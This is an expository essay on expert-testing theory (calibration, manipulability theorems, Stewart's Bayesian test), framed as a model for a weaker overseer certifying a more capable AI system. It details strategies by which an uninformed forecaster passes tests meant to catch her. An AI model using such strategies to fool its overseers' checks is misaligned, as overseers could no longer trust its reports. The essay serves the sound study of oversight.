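# When an overseer can certify an honest expert, and why fast learning gets in the way

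## Testing a forecaster who may know more than you

Expert testing, a field on the border of game theory and statistics, studies how to judge someone who forecasts probabilities without knowing the right probabilities yourself. A single event rarely helps, because a forecast that gives a recession a 5 percent chance is consistent with either outcome. So the judge needs a rule for reaching a verdict from a long record of forecasts and outcomes, and a forecaster who knows the rule can shape her forecasts to satisfy it. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the subject "strategic hypothesis testing".

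Early results on testing forecasters were mostly negative. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) discusses a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on roughly 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Foster and Vohra found a randomised method that lets a forecaster with no knowledge of weather meet this requirement, whatever the weather does. Later papers extended the finding to much wider classes of tests.

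Some tests escape these results, but with drawbacks. One, from *Nonmanipulable Bayesian testing* by the economist Colin Stewart (2011), scores an expert against the judge's own predictions. It can reject an expert who knows and honestly reports the true probabilities when the judge, updating on the data without help, was quickly approaching the truth. This is surprising because a judge who has the right probabilities can compare anyone's forecasts with them. Stewart explains the reason in a 2009 working paper of the same title. A pretender who knows the judge's starting beliefs learns whatever the judge learns. If the pretender then stays close to the judge's forecasts, the data cannot reliably show which of the two is nearer the truth.

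### The model

In each period the outcome is 0 or 1. Before each outcome, the expert, who has seen all the earlier ones, announces a probability that it will be 1. The overseer, who sets the test, sees only these forecasts and the outcomes. Some probability law generates the outcomes. It may be as simple as tossing the same biased coin every period, or it may let each period's chances depend on the whole history before it.

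An honest expert knows the law and reports the true probability each time. Stewart points out that she doesn't need the full law, only the next-outcome probabilities along the history that actually unfolds. An uninformed expert doesn't know the law, but she knows the test and, in Stewart's version, the overseer's prior beliefs. She chooses her forecasts to pass the test, randomizing if that helps. The papers assume that an expert who knows the law also reports it, though she could know it without reporting it.

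A test can err by rejecting an honest expert (an honest failure, or type I error in statistics) or by passing an uninformed forecaster. From here on, "certify" means to pass honest experts with high probability while failing uninformed forecasters.

The second error needs a careful definition, because any uninformed expert might pass by luck. The concern in the literature is an uninformed expert who can pass without relying on luck. The paradigm is the set of laws that the overseer allows as possible truths. A test is manipulable if an uninformed expert has some strategy that passes with high probability whichever law in the paradigm generates the data. In *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) require the strategy to pass with probability above 1 − ε under every law in the paradigm, for a small ε that they fix in advance.

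To escape that label, a test only needs to make each strategy fail under at least one law, possibly one that nobody expects. Pomatto, following earlier work by Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni, justifies this fairly weak requirement through incentives. Suppose that passing brings a reward and failing a loss, and that the uninformed expert judges every strategy by its worst case. If every strategy's worst case is near-certain failure, she stays away from the test, while an honest expert, almost sure of passing, takes it. Stewart sets a stricter requirement, that a pretender should fail under most laws, weighted by how plausible the overseer finds them.

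An important restriction is to make the test path-only, meaning that it uses only the forecasts the expert made along the history that occurred. Sandroni and Shmaya trace this to the statistician Philip Dawid's "prequential principle" of 1984. The alternative is to demand the expert's entire law at the start, including what she would forecast after histories that never happen. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) uses this extra information to build a test that rarely rejects the true law and that no strategy can manipulate. In many settings, however, an overseer sees one forecast at a time and cannot get the entire law.

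### The overseer's forecast and the score

Stewart's overseer does not know the law but has a prior, a probability distribution over the laws that might be true. The prior reflects the overseer's ignorance of the process, which more knowledge could remove, leaving only the chance described by the law itself, which even someone who understood the process perfectly would face.

She forecasts the next outcome by averaging the probabilities that the laws give it, weighting each law by her current belief in it. After seeing the outcome, she uses Bayes' rule to shift her belief towards the laws that made it more likely. Suppose she thinks the data come from tosses of a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Her probability that the next toss is a 1 is then (ones so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). This starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 if the first toss is a 1, or to 1/3 if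 it is a 0.

The score compares the two parties. It is the probability that the expert's forecasts gave the observed data, divided by the probability that the overseer's forecasts gave it. Each of these probabilities is a product, with one factor per period. If the coin in fact lands 1 with probability 0.8 and an honest expert says so twice, there are four possible results after two periods:

| Outcomes | Honest expert | Overseer | Score |
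|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1.92 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 0.96 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 0.96 |
| 0, 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 0.12 |

The average of these scores, weighted by the overseer's probabilities, is exactly 1. This would be true for any other forecasts too, because the probabilities that an expert gives to the four histories always add up to 1. So the overseer doesn't expect anyone who knows only what she knows to score above 1 on average. Weighted by the true probabilities, the honest expert's average score is about 1.54. A score of this kind gets its power from the difference between these two averages, though the signal is weak over two periods, since the honest expert still ends below 1 with probability 0.36.

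They also show its weakness, which is that a pretender who only has to finish slightly above 1 need not raise her average. Pomatto gives a general recipe, which two periods are enough to illustrate. The uninformed expert picks one of the four histories at random, declares it impossible, and scales up the overseer's probabilities for the other three. If she excludes "0, 0", for instance, she forecasts 3/4 in the first period. In the second she forecasts 2/3 after a one, and after a zero she announces that a one is certain. Her score is then 1.5 on each of the remaining histories and zero on the excluded one, so she passes with probability at least 3/4 whatever happens. With ten periods there are 1,024 histories, and she fails with probability at most 1/1,024. An uninformed expert can therefore manipulate the simple rule "pass if the score is above 1 on a fixed date" when she may announce any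 law she likes. Pomatto repairs the rule by restricting the laws she may announce. Stewart lets the data run forever and fails any expert whose forecasts stay too near the overseer's.

### When the overseer catches up

Stewart's repair makes it important to know when an overseer's forecasts approach the truth by themselves. An older theory, of merging, addresses this question. Merging means that one forecaster's probabilities for all future events converge to another's as data accumulate, even for events that take forever to settle, such as the exact long-run share of ones. Weak merging requires this convergence only for the next outcome. The distinction comes from work on games, where Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied several senses of merging to understand how players converge to an equilibrium.

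David Blackwell and Lester Dubins found the central condition in 1962. The true law must be absolutely continuous with respect to the overseer's averaged law, the one her forecasts follow. This means that every event to which she gives probability zero also has probability zero under the true law. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that her probabilities then merge with the true ones, except on a set of histories that has probability zero under the true law. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, add that the condition is essentially necessary. An overseer who gives every finite history positive probability can merge with the truth only if the condition holds.

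The proof in QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two laws assign to the data so far. With the true law in the numerator, this ratio is the honest expert's score. Under absolute continuity, it converges to a finite positive number. Further outcomes then barely favour one forecaster over the other, so their probabilities for the future have to agree, and a longer record stops helping the honest expert.

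With finitely many possibilities, absolute continuity is close to simple open-mindedness, but over infinite sequences it requires far more. The earlier overseer, who finds every bias of the coin equally plausible, fails to meet it when the true bias is 0.8. Under the true law, the long-run share of ones is certain to be exactly 0.8. She gives that event probability zero, because a number picked evenly from the whole interval has no chance of hitting any particular point. Her next-outcome forecast converges to 0.8, so she merges weakly, but she never merges in full. QuantEcon's notes show that the largest gap between her probabilities for future events and the true ones stays at 1, the maximum, however much data she sees.

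The theorem would apply if she had put even 1 percent of her belief on a bias of exactly 0.8. Kalai and Lehrer, in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, call this kind of initial belief a "grain of truth".

The theorem's requirement can also be explained through bets. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, reprove the theorem by showing that lasting disagreement lets two forecasters bet against each other forever, each sure of winning. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair and Beth is certain that it lands 1 with probability 0.6. Each round, Ann pays Beth 9 dollars on a one, and Beth pays Ann 11 dollars on a zero. Each expects to gain a dollar a round, and by the law of large numbers each is certain that her average gain will approach a dollar in the long run. The event that Beth profits in the long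 run therefore has probability 1 under her law and probability 0 under Ann's. Laws related in this way are called singular, and they can be told apart with unlimited data. For the theorem to apply, an overseer's beliefs must not allow such a series of bets against the true law.

*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* shows that, with probability one, two priors picked at random from the space of all priors are singular and have no chance of merging, even weakly. People do not pick their priors at random. They start from shared theories and evidence, so the result is a better measure of how much structure the assumption imposes than of how often real overseers fail to learn.

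### Why the supervisor of an AI model is in a similar position

In scalable oversight, a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls for supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable once models reach broadly human-level performance and go beyond it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, so the overseer need not be a person.

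The theorems about expert testing concern forecasters in general, so they apply to AI models only as far as their assumptions hold there. Several of those assumptions fit well. A supervisor who asks a model how likely it is that a software change will cause a fault, or that a compound will bind to a protein, gets a probability and later, perhaps, learns the result. She has her own opinions, but they are worse than a competent model's would be. Bowman and colleagues describe overseers in this position, who have capable help they cannot trust and no straightforward way to be sure that any decision is right. Even the assumption that the pretender knows the overseer's prior is plausible for a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing what people tend to expect.

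Other assumptions fit less well. The theory assumes that outcomes arrive every period, forever, but many questions people ask models never get a checked answer. It also assumes that an expert who knows the law reports it, which rules out the deliberately misleading models that Bowman and colleagues worry about.

### Where researchers disagree

Some take the impossibility results as the main lesson. Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that every path-only test that passes all honest experts is manipulable, even with infinite data. The proof requires only that the test be a Borel function, a technical condition that any rule usable in practice meets. An overseer who wants a test that works must therefore give something up.

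Stewart accepts that the test will fail some honest experts, and designs it so that this happens when the overseer learns fast. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, make a similar tradeoff with a test that uses calibration instead of the score.

Other work still requires a test to pass every honest expert, but restricts the theories that an expert may put forward. Pomatto and colleagues let the expert state a complete opinion about the future. If she may state any opinion, every test that passes honest experts is manipulable, but a nonmanipulable test exists if she may state only opinions for which the conclusion of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds. On this account, testing works where data bring people with compatible beliefs into agreement, which seems to be the same situation in which Stewart's test has difficulty. Whether the two results conflict depends on what kind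 of learning each one concerns and how fast that learning happens.

Another approach is to compare two forecasters. If at least one is informed, each can be checked against the other. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) studies tests that rank the two instead of passing or failing each separately.

Besides checking whether forecasts come true, an overseer of an AI model can question the model, or have two copies of it argue opposite sides in front of her, a method called debate. Engels and colleagues estimate that when the supervised system is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, and the other three oversight games they studied 13.5 percent of the time or less. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would be expected to score about ten points out of eleven.

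## Why a test that passes every honest expert can be gamed

An overseer who knows little about a process has good reason to want a test that passes every honest expert, whichever law governs the process. If she could rule out some laws in advance, she would have less need of an expert. But pretenders can also pass such a test. This was first proved for calibration, a test familiar from weather forecasting.

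### Calibration

A cruder test than calibration compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a way to pass it with no knowledge of the weather. The forecaster says 50 percent on the first day. After that, the forecaster says 100 percent whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0 percent whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, even if every forecast after the first was completely wrong.

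Calibration detects this trick because it groups the days by forecast and compares each group's forecast with how often it rained. If it never rains on the days with a 100 percent forecast, the gap in that group is 100 points. The calibration score is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of days in each group. A good score doesn't require much skill. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50 percent every day is as well calibrated as one who predicts each day correctly. But she needs some luck, since it has to rain on half the days.

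Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) removed the need for luck. It treats forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule without randomizing, Nature can make rain fall exactly when the rule gives a forecast below 50 percent, so every forecast misses by at least 50 points. (*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with the first argument that no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence.) If the forecaster randomizes, Nature may know her method and all her past forecasts, but it has to choose today's weather without seeing today's random draw. Foster and Vohra found that she can then be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that this guarantee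 disappears if someone who controls the outcome hears the forecast first.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journal editors rejected the paper without review, saying the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to go from technical report to publication.

A short proof that Hart found in 1995 shows why the pretender can pass. Suppose the forecaster knew how Nature chose the weather, and therefore the true chance of rain each day. She could announce that chance rounded to the nearest 10 percent, so a forecast of 70 percent would mean a true chance between 65 and 75 percent. Rounding would add an error of at most 5 points and luck, over enough days, at most about 5 more, which keeps the total within 10. So she has a good reply to any opponent whose method she knows.

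The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, turns these separate replies into a single method that works against every opponent. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. If she knows how often her opponent shows heads, she can win at least half the time by always showing the side he shows more often. The theorem then implies that one way of randomizing wins at least half the time against everyone, and tossing the coin is such a way. Hart notes that this kind of inference is usually a fallacy, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of every child. It is valid here because both players have finitely many options and may randomize.

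The proof also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percent and a million for 1 percent.

### The general theorem

Little of this proof depends on calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) uses a version of the minimax theorem to extend the result to other tests. In the game, Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes, and the expert chooses a theory, which gives a forecast for every history that could arise. The expert wins if her theory passes the overseer's test.

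If Nature randomizes, it does so according to some probability law. An expert who knew that law could announce it, and a test that passes honest experts 95 percent of the time would pass her just as often. The expert therefore has a good reply to every law. Where the minimax theorem applies, she also has a single way of picking theories at random that passes with a probability as close to 95 percent as she likes, whatever sequence of outcomes Nature produces. To find it, she needs to know the test but nothing about the process.

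The good replies exist because of the overseer's promise to honest experts. If she makes the test gentler, so that honest experts pass 99 percent of the time, a pretender can pass about 99 percent of the time too. A bigger penalty for failing doesn't help either. Olszewski and Sandroni show that terms that attract every honest expert also attract an uninformed expert who judges them by her worst case, because her worst-case risk of failing is practically the same as theirs.

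The proof requires only that, whatever the law, the informed expert could announce some theory, true or not, that would probably pass.

### What the theorem assumes

The minimax theorem can fail when the players have infinitely many options. Hart mentions a game in which each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. If you know how your opponent chooses, you can name a number that almost certainly beats his, but no method of choosing does well against every opponent. A test that may run forever creates an infinite game, so theorists had to extend the theorem in stages.

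Sandroni's theorem covers path-only tests that reach a verdict by a fixed date. Olszewski and Sandroni allow the record to grow without limit, as long as any rejection comes at a finite date and is based on forecasts for periods up to that date. Their overseer may also use forecasts the expert would have made after histories that didn't occur, provided those forecasts are for dates already past. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya 2008) covers path-only tests that give their verdict only after infinitely many periods. Its proof uses Donald Martin's 1998 theorem about infinite games.

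Shmaya also found two kinds of period-by-period test that cannot be gamed, but neither is much use in practice. One depends on a set whose existence mathematicians can prove only with the axiom of choice. In the other, the expert must state each period the probability of an event that no finite record can confirm or rule out, such as ones continuing to appear forever.

The theorem also assumes that the uninformed expert knows the test or, if the overseer draws it at random, the odds of the draw. Keeping both secret does help the overseer. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a two-period example in which the advantage goes to whoever foresees the other's plan. The tests in it are so harsh that they guarantee an honest expert only a 3/8 chance of passing. A pretender who foresees the test can secure nearly the same 3/8, whereas an overseer who foresees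 the pretender's strategy can hold the pretender to 2/8 in the worst case. An overseer who reuses the same test will have trouble keeping it secret.

### Asking for the whole theory

An overseer can escape the theorem by demanding the expert's whole theory at the start. Dekel and Feinberg (2005) first showed this in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, with a test that passes honest experts with probability 1 and that no pretender can manipulate. Their proof of nonmanipulability relies on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the hypothesis in *A nonmanipulable test*. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) lists Dekel and Feinberg's work among the impossibility results, even though it contains a nonmanipulable test.

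In a simplified version of their test, the overseer first fixes a list of sequences that includes a continuation of every possible opening, such as all the sequences that contain only zeros from some date on. When the expert hands over a theory, she draws a zone around each listed sequence, containing every other sequence that agrees with it up to some date. She sets these dates late enough that, according to the theory, the chance of the actual sequence landing in any of the zones is at most 1 in 1,000. The expert fails if it lands in one, so an honest expert fails with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The full version of the test reduces this probability to zero.

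Suppose a pretender picks her theory at random. Different theories have different zones, but around any one listed sequence each theory's zone begins at some finite date. So by some late enough date, the zones of nearly all the theories she might pick have begun. If the actual sequence follows the listed one until then and departs from it later, she almost certainly fails. The overseer needs the whole theory to draw the zones, because their size can depend on the probability the theory gives to a listed sequence that never fully occurs.

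This exception is real but narrow. Olszewski and Sandroni show only that each strategy an uninformed expert might use fails on some sequences, and that these sequences form a large set in a topological sense. As Sandroni and Shmaya remark, results of this type do not establish how likely the test is to expose an uninformed expert.

*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows that if a test passes honest experts with high probability under every law, a pretender can probably pass it for any number of periods she fixes in advance, even a million, whatever the data. The overseer would have to wait longer than she planned for, without knowing how long that is.

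A second result in the same paper matters more for an overseer who has a prior. For any single law, the pretender can choose a strategy that passes under that law almost as often as an honest expert is sure to, even if the overseer has the pretender's whole theory and unlimited data. This includes the averaged law that the overseer's own forecasts follow, so the overseer should expect that the pretender will probably pass. So no test that passes every honest expert can meet Stewart's stricter requirement that pretenders fail under most of the laws the overseer finds plausible.

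### Limiting the pretender's computing power

The minimax argument shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that anyone could compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a test that runs quickly, but an uninformed forecaster can fool it only if she can solve very hard computational problems.

In a 2006 version of the paper, Fortnow and Vohra explain the idea with prime factors. The zeros and ones encode a number, followed by a list of its supposed prime factors. An expert fails only if the list is correct and, once the number was known, she gave that list a probability below some threshold, say 5 percent. Each number has only one correct list, so an honest expert fails less than 5 percent of the time. To pass on every sequence, a pretender has to give the correct factors at least 5 percent for every number that might come up. Anyone could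 then factor a large number by drawing lists at random from her forecasts and checking each one, which is easy, and would need about 20 tries on average. Factoring large numbers is so hard that many commercial encryption systems depend on the difficulty.

Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little bearing on practical forecasting algorithms. That seems too strong, because their factoring test passes everybody unless the data happen to contain a correct factorization, which is unlikely in a record of rainfall. Computational hardness protects the overseer only under laws that have a hard problem built into them. Fortnow and Vohra partly acknowledge this when they say that their proofs need Nature to be capable of complicated distributions. Some ordinary tests also take little computation to game. The trick against the comparison of averages needs only a running total, and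 there are simple procedures for passing the calibration test.

They also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, there is a path-only test that forecasters below that limit can't game. The test itself can take somewhat more computing time than that limit, so an overseer with fewer resources than the expert can't count on being able to run it.

### Which honest experts to fail

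An overseer who sees one forecast at a time, and who cannot count on secrecy or on the pretender's lack of computing power, must therefore accept a test that fails some honest experts. Such a test can still be gamed, and one example is Pomatto's simple rule, "pass if the score is above 1 on a fixed date". When the true law is the overseer's own averaged law, this rule is certain to fail the honest expert, because she makes the same forecasts as the overseer and her score is always exactly 1. Yet an uninformed expert can pass over n periods with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ by excluding one history at random.

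The pretender's forecasts can be almost identical to the overseer's. Suppose the overseer always forecasts a 50 percent chance of a one, and the pretender has excluded a run of ten zeros. She opens with 50.05 percent, and once a one appears she forecasts 50 percent for the rest of the record. Her forecasts would differ noticeably from the overseer's only after a long run of zeros, reaching 67 percent after eight and 100 percent after nine. Her passing score is 1,024/1,023.

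The pretender's margin is so thin that a higher bar stops her. Suppose the overseer keeps forecasting 50 percent but demands a score of at least 20. If the coin is fair, the average score is 1 whatever the pretender does, so she reaches 20 with probability at most 1 in 20. The higher bar also means that honest experts need a longer record to pass, especially when the truth is close to the overseer's forecasts. An expert who knows that the coin lands 1 with probability 0.6 cannot pass after ten tosses, because even ten ones in a row would give her a score of only 6.2. After 1,000 tosses she passes more than 99 percent of the time. But an honest expert who knows that the coin is fair stays at 1 and fails however long the record is.

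The overseer therefore has to choose which honest experts to fail. Some researchers rule out certain laws before testing starts, whereas Stewart accepts failing the experts whose law the overseer would soon have learned on her own.

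## Stewart's test: passing honest experts where the overseer learns slowly

In Stewart's test, the overseer's prior determines which honest experts fail. The test may reject an expert who knows the truth, as long as the overseer considered such a rejection unlikely before seeing any data.

To defend this, Stewart considers what kind of overseer would insist on passing every honest expert. If a test that passes them all is changed to fail anyone who announces one particular law, an overseer whose prior gives that law zero probability expects to lose nothing. She would object only if she judged tests by their worst case over a set of priors, at least one of which gave that law positive probability. To object whichever law was picked, she would need such a prior for every law. Stewart regards this as an extreme aversion to uncertainty. He assumes instead that the overseer has a single prior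 and wants both kinds of error to be improbable under it.

### The two conditions

The test runs for ever. An expert passes if she meets two conditions:

1. Her score stays above 1 in the long run. More exactly, from some period on it never again falls below some fixed level that is higher than 1.
2. The squared gaps between her forecasts and the overseer's add up to infinity.

The second is the closeness condition. A constant gap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared gaps every period, so the sum eventually exceeds any limit. If the gap starts at 0.1 and halves every period, the sum never exceeds 0.0134, and the expert fails however high her score is. Gaps that shrink to zero can still satisfy the condition if they shrink slowly enough.

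Without this condition, a pretender could get ahead by luck and then copy the overseer. Suppose the overseer always forecasts 50 percent and the pretender opens with 60 percent. If the outcome is a one, her score is 1.2. She then copies the overseer's forecast in every later period, which multiplies her score by 1 each time, so it stays at 1.2.

If the coin is fair, this works half the time. A pretender who aims for a score of only 1.01 can do much better. After each miss, she bets just enough to reach 1.01 if the next bet wins. She gets six attempts before her score is too low to recover in a single step, so she succeeds with probability at least 63/64. Stewart notes that some such strategy has a chance of working unless the overseer is certain of the entire sequence in advance. The closeness condition rules out all these strategies, because a pretender who eventually copies forever has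 only finitely many gaps to add up.

Raising the bar to 20 would also make it harder for such a pretender to pass, but she could still pass up to 5 percent of the time. With the closeness condition, the height of the bar doesn't matter. As the proof below shows, the score of an expert who stays far enough from the overseer goes to infinity if she is honest and to zero if she is a pretender, so a bar of 1 and a bar of a million give the same verdict.

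Stewart's guarantee covers every strategy a pretender might use, so the overseer doesn't need a theory of how pretenders behave. If she instead used Bayes' rule to update her probability that the expert is honest, she would have to guess how a pretender would forecast.

### What the test guarantees

Let ε be the prior probability that the overseer learns fast, in the sense that the squared gaps between her forecasts and the true probabilities have a finite sum. In Proposition 1, Stewart proves that

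- an honest expert passes with probability 1 − ε, and
- an uninformed expert passes with probability 0, whatever her strategy.

Both probabilities are calculated by drawing a law from the overseer's prior and then generating the data from that law. A pretender may still pass under particular laws, but the overseer gives the set of such laws probability zero. The test therefore meets the stricter requirement that pretenders should fail under most of the laws the overseer finds plausible. If ε is zero, the verdict is almost surely right for both kinds of expert.

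The minimax argument does not apply here, because the forecaster has no good reply to the overseer's averaged law. Under that law, an honest expert fails the closeness condition, and the score of an expert who kept her forecasts away from the overseer's would fall to zero. Stewart points out that one such law is enough to block the argument, even if the overseer thinks it very improbable.

### An overseer who never catches up

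Suppose that a fair coin toss each period decides whether the outcome is a one with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The expert sees the toss before she forecasts. The overseer knows how the process works but doesn't see the tosses. Past outcomes carry no information about the next toss, so the overseer forecasts 0.5 every period. Her forecast always differs from an honest expert's by 0.3, so the sum of the squared differences grows by 0.09 every period without limit, and ε is zero.

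When the outcome the honest expert thought more likely occurs, her score is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Otherwise it is multiplied by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The natural logarithm of her score, measured in nats, therefore grows by 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats a period on average. Over 50 periods this comes to 9.6 nats, or a score of about 15,000.

A pretender who says 0.8 or 0.2 at random has the same two factors, but each comes up half the time, so she loses about 0.22 nats a period on average.

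| After 50 periods | Honest expert | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score | about 15,000 | about 1/70,000 |
| Chance of a score above 1 | 98.6% | 0.8% |

The guesser's average score is still exactly 1, because 1.6 and 0.4 average to 1. A few extremely lucky runs keep the average that high. Someone who guesses right 50 times in a row scores 16 billion.

Stewart's pretender knows nothing beyond the overseer's prior, so the proposition doesn't cover experts who know a little more. Suppose an expert gets a tip about which outcome is more likely on each toss, and the tip is right 60 percent of the time. The outcome then matches her tip with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If she forecasts 0.56 or 0.44, depending on the tip, she gains only about 0.007 nats a period on average. But her forecasts always stay 0.06 away from the overseer's, so she keeps gaining and eventually passes.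 Passing is therefore evidence that an expert knows something the overseer doesn't, but not necessarily that she knows the true probabilities.

### Why a pretender's score falls to zero

Suppose the overseer assigns probability q to the next outcome being a one, and the pretender assigns it probability p. The pretender's score is multiplied by p/q if the outcome is a one and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it isn't. Under the overseer's beliefs, these happen with probabilities q and 1 − q, so the average factor is p + (1 − p) = 1. The score is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. By a standard theorem, a martingale that cannot fall below zero converges almost surely to a finite limit, which the pretender needs to be above 1.

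The proof rules this out by looking at square roots. The average square root of the factor is

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

This equals 1 when the two forecasts agree and is smaller whenever they differ. In the example, 1.6 and 0.4 average to 1, but their square roots average to 0.949. Stewart shows that when the forecasts differ by δ, the expected square root is at most √(1 − δ²), which it reaches when p and q lie equally far on either side of 1/2. So a gap of 0.3 shrinks the expected square root by at least 4.6 percent, and a gap of 0.1 by at least 0.5 percent.

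Dividing the square root of the score by the product of all these averages so far gives another martingale, because each period's factor divided by its own average has an average of 1. This martingale therefore also settles at a finite limit. The square root of the score equals this martingale times the product of the averages. If the squared gaps add up to infinity, that product shrinks to zero, and so does the score.

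So a pretender ends with a score of zero if she keeps her distance, and she fails the closeness condition if she doesn't. Randomizing can't help her, because every strategy she could pick fails with probability 1.

For an honest expert, the roles are reversed, because the overseer's probabilities are the wrong ones. If the squared gaps add up to infinity, then under the true law the inverse of the score goes to zero and the score goes to infinity. An honest expert can therefore fail only through the closeness condition.

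For the random guesser, the average square root is √0.9 per period, or 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.072 after 50 periods. A quantity that is never negative and averages 0.072 can exceed 1 with probability at most 0.072, so the proof bounds her chance of being ahead at about 7 percent. Her actual chance is 0.8 percent, because she needs at least 34 lucky guesses out of 50.

### A verdict in finite time

No finite record can show whether a sum will go to infinity, because an expert who has copied the overseer so far might start to differ tomorrow. In its current form, the test therefore never gives an overseer a result to act on.

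The same proof gives a practical substitute, though. The overseer waits until the squared gaps add up to 6, then passes the expert if the expert's score is above 1. Under the overseer's beliefs, a pretender passes with probability at most e⁻³, or about 5 percent. An honest expert fails with probability at most 5 percent too. The wait is 67 periods if the gap is always 0.3, and 600 if it is always 0.1. If the overseer also sets a deadline, she has to fail everyone whose total hasn't reached 6 by then, including honest experts who happen to agree with her.

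Pomatto reaches a finite verdict differently. He shows that when ε is zero, the prior puts all its weight on laws that are singular with respect to the overseer's averaged law, so enough data would separate each of them from her forecasts. If the expert hands over the whole law at the start, the overseer can calculate in advance how many observations that law needs, then apply the rule "score above 1" after that many observations. An overseer who sees one forecast at a time can't do this calculation, but she can keep track of the gaps.

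Stewart's proof extends one half of a 1948 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani to forecasts that depend on earlier outcomes. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, drops the assumption that any law generates the data. He imagines two forecasters, each paired with a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecaster announces. A gambler who gets very rich has discredited his forecaster.

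Vovk gives the gamblers betting rules under which the forecasts alone determine the product of their fortunes. If one forecaster always says 0.5 and the other says 0.8 or 0.2, the product after 50 periods is 194, so at least one gambler must have 13.9 dollars or more. A gambler betting against a forecaster with the right probabilities would reach that amount at most about 7 percent of the time.

His theorem also covers two forecasters whose forecasts stay close to each other. If the distances between their forecasts have a finite sum, and neither forecaster rules out anything the other considers possible, then any data that discredit one can also discredit the other.

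### When the overseer learns too

The overseer learns fast if we change the example so that a fair coin decides between 0.8 and 0.2 only once, at the start, and the result applies to every outcome. She again begins at 0.5. But if 8 of the first 10 outcomes are ones, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 4,096 to 1, and her next forecast is within 0.02 percentage points of 80 percent.

An honest expert can now show very little of what she knows. The overseer's averaged law puts half its weight on the true law, so it assigns any data at least half the probability that the true law does. The honest expert's score therefore cannot exceed 2, however many periods the test runs.

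Stewart explains that a pretender who knows the prior learns along with the overseer. By the eleventh period she too forecasts almost exactly 80 percent, so agreement with the truth no longer distinguishes the honest expert from her.

That leaves the first few forecasts, where the pretender can guess. If she picks one of the two probabilities at random and sticks to it, her record is identical to an honest expert's half the time, so any test that passes honest experts will pass her about half the time. Stewart's test avoids this by failing everybody, since ε is 1 for this prior.

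With only two possible laws, no test could do much better. But the closeness condition also makes the test fail honest experts in cases where testing could work reasonably well. Suppose the overseer considers a hundred coins with different biases and gives each a probability of 1 percent. She still learns fast, so the test fails every honest expert, even though one who names the right bias from the start ends with a score close to 100. A pretender has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so requiring a score of 20, without the closeness condition, would distinguish the two quite well.

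Fast learning limits the evidence an honest expert can provide but doesn't necessarily remove it. If the overseer initially gives the exact truth a positive probability, the limit on the score is one divided by that probability. The lower that probability, the more the expert's early forecasts count. Stewart's test discards this evidence so that pretenders fail with certainty. With a hundred coins, a pretender has a 1 percent chance of guessing the right one and passing, and the only way to eliminate that chance is to fail the honest expert too.

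Squared gaps also understate disagreements about rare events. Suppose that from the second period on, the chance of an accident in period t is either 2/t or 0, with equal odds each time, and only the expert sees which. The overseer always says 1/t. The gap is then 1/t, and the squared gaps have a finite sum, so an honest expert fails by that measure. But she gains roughly 0.69/t nats a period, and those gains add up to infinity, so her score grows without limit.

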